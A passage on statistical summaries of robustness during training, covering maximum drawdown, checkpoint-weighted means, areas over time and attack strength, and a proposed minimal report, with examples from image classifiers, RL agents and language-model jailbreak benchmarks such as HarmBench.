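### Calculate the drawdown before averaging

The SafeRL average misses a 31-point loss because robustness to PAIR rose while robustness to GCG fell. In general, if $\bar R(t)$ is now the average of $K$ curves at time $t$, each with its own maximum drawdown $D^*_k$, then the maximum drawdown of the average is at most the average of the drawdowns:

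$$D^*(\bar R)\leq\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D^*_k.$$

The maximum drawdown of the average curve is at most the average of the separate curves' maximum drawdowns. Between any two checkpoints, the average curve falls by the average of the separate falls, and none of those can exceed the maximum drawdown of its own curve. The two values are equal only if all the curves have their largest fall between the same two checkpoints.

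The classifier that trained on four attacks in sequence has maximum drawdowns of 24.2 points for $\ell_2$, 50.6 for StAdv, 22.3 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2.9 for ReColor. These average 25.0 points, but the average curve has a maximum drawdown of only 4.4 points.

The same thing happens when researchers average several runs. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) plots five separate runs of TD3 for each task, without smoothing. On a pole-balancing task, the system could reach the maximum score of 1,000 and then do very badly at a later evaluation. Suppose each of five runs scores 1,000 except for one drop to zero, and no two drops overlap. The average never falls below 800, so its maximum drawdown is 200, although every run had a drawdown of 1,000.

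### Choosing a number for the purpose

The choice of summary depends on which checkpoint people will use. If $p_i$ is the probability that they use checkpoint $i$, the robustness they can expect is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,R(t_i).$$

The trajectory mean is the expected robustness if people are equally likely to use any checkpoint, and the final value is the expected robustness if they are certain to use the last one. In an intermediate case, where there is a 50% chance that people use the last checkpoint and the other nine are equally likely, the expected robustness is 47.9% for run A and 35.5% for run B, although their means are identical.

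The time-weighted mean is a good choice when training might stop at any moment, such as when someone else may need the computer. It is also higher for methods that learn quickly, which is useful when comparing how much training each method needs. It is a poor guide when people will use one particular checkpoint.

The best value is the right summary for someone who will deploy the checkpoint that achieved it, provided that they saved that checkpoint and confirmed its robustness on new inputs. But different attacks can have different best checkpoints, as they did for the networks trained with the LPIPS attack, so the best values for several attacks may not all be achievable with a single checkpoint.

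Tessler and colleagues show the effect of skipping the confirmation. Their training method keeps a stored network and replaces it only if a new one does significantly better in fresh tests of both. A variant uses the stored network's old score instead of retesting it, and replaces it with any network that has a higher average. They point out that the old score is biased, but the variant did about as well as their main method on CVaR of the changes. This may be because a lucky score is hard to beat, so the network seldom changes and seldom gets worse. In that case, a low risk of a sudden fall would be little evidence that the network is good.

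The final value matters most if people will use the last checkpoint, but it depends on when the run stops. Wang and colleagues' main comparison reports the attack success rate after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but for some analyses they continued to 1,000 steps to find out whether the loss of safety lasted. If a run stops too soon, a temporary loss can look permanent, and a slow loss may not have begun. Reports should therefore give the planned length of the run along with the final value.

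Drawdown is best for detecting any fall in robustness, but it doesn't show whether the model recovered. When the classifier trained on attacks in sequence had regained its robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks, its best-minus-final gap was zero but its maximum drawdown was still 24.2 points. The earlier loss matters to someone who used the model throughout, but not to someone who deploys it only after the recovery. OLMo 3 Think lost 3.3 points after DPO, then more than regained them during reinforcement learning. Reporting the gap and the maximum drawdown together distinguishes a temporary loss from a lasting one.

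### Area over time and area over attack strength

"Area under the curve" can mean two different things in this field, depending on what the horizontal axis shows. If $R(t,\epsilon)$ is robust accuracy at time $t$ against attacks with limit $\epsilon$, the time-weighted mean fixes the limit and averages over a training run of length $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^{T}R(t,\epsilon)\,dt.$$

The other kind fixes the checkpoint and averages over attack strengths up to a target limit $\epsilon_g$:

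$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}R(t,\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, call the second quantity expected robustness, meaning the expected accuracy if the attacker's limit is equally likely to be any value from zero to $\epsilon_g$. They used it to compare two ways of adversarially fine-tuning six pretrained image networks on five datasets, for 50 epochs each. One keeps the attack limit fixed. The other trains without attacks for 12 epochs, raises the limit steadily until epoch 37, then holds it at $\epsilon_g$.

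At $\epsilon_g=4/255$, the gradual schedule gave higher expected robustness than the fixed limit for all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but lower robust accuracy at the full limit for nine of them. The table gives three examples, in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Attack limit in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, Stanford Dogs | fixed | 68.90 | 31.61 | 50.61 |
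| | gradual | 78.39 | 26.31 | 53.19 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | fixed | 67.47 | 40.02 | 53.74 |
| | gradual | 76.55 | 34.74 | 55.67 |
| ViT, Stanford Dogs | fixed | 56.40 | 19.97 | 36.93 |
| | gradual | 70.69 | 15.69 | 41.62 |

Expected robustness can rise while robust accuracy falls because the area includes clean accuracy, at $\epsilon=0$. If accuracy fell in a straight line as the limit grew, the area would be the average of clean and robust accuracy, so it would rise whenever clean accuracy gained more than robust accuracy lost. The ConvNeXt figures roughly fit this, with averages of 50.3% and 52.4%.

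Ngnawé and colleagues argue that expected robustness is more realistic because not every input comes from an attacker, and they suggest changing the weights to suit the application. Their argument is a good reason to include clean accuracy, but an attacker who can use the full limit has little reason to choose a random smaller one. The area is also less sensitive to late losses than robust accuracy at the full limit. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points while clean accuracy rose by 0.5. If accuracy is interpolated linearly between no attack and the full limit, the area over attack strength would fall by only about 3.9 points. Averaging that area over the training run would shrink the loss further.

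Areas over attack strength have appeared in reinforcement learning too. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four world-model agents, systems that learn to predict their surroundings and use the predictions to choose actions. The attacker altered the images the agents received in 20 simulated control tasks. With $R(\epsilon)$ now standing for an agent's score under attacks with limit $\epsilon$, the summary is

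$$\text{nAUC}=\frac{1}{(\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0)\,C_B}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{R(\epsilon_k)+R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}(\epsilon_{k+1}-\epsilon_k),$$

where $C_B$ is a constant for each set of tasks, such as 1,000 for tasks with scores up to 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues call this area "clean-normalized", but they divide by the same constant for every agent, whatever its own score without attacks. On one set of tasks, the agents' clean scores ranged from 859 to 943, so their nAUC values would range from 0.86 to 0.94 even if attacks had no effect. The reported figure also averages results from single-step and multi-step attacks. An agent that scored 0.9 against single-step attacks and 0.1 against the stronger multi-step attacks would get the same 0.5 as one that scored 0.5 against both.

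Ehghaghi and colleagues' average efficiency uses a third axis, the attacker's computation. Any paper that reports an area should state its axis and the values it held fixed.

### A minimal report

A short report on robustness during training needs five things:

- The curve, with the training step of each measurement, the attack and its budget. A table of the values lets readers calculate any other summary.
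- The final value, with an interval and the planned length of the run.
- The confirmed best value, measured on inputs that played no part in choosing the checkpoint.
- The maximum drawdown, with an interval and the two checkpoints it compares. Since noise alone produces some drawdown, it also helps to give the amount expected from a run that lost nothing.
- The worst slice, meaning the class, attack type or kind of request with the lowest final robustness, and the slice with the largest drawdown if that is a different one.

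The published results for Tulu 3 include almost everything such a report needs. Under the template attack on HarmBench, robustness falls from its best value of 0.50 after SFT to 0.33 and then to a final value of 0.10 ± 0.01 after RLVR. The best value on JailbreakBench, also after SFT, is 0.49, but this only partly confirms the HarmBench result because the benchmarks overlap. The drawdown from SFT to RLVR is 40 points on HarmBench, with an uncertainty of 2 to 8 points depending on the method, and 37 points on JailbreakBench. Of the three attacks, the template attack has the lowest final robustness and the largest drawdown on HarmBench, while PAIR's drawdown is one point larger on JailbreakBench. The breakdown by harm category covers Qwen3-4B and SafeRL but not Tulu 3, so it is unknown which kind of request the final Tulu 3 model resists least.
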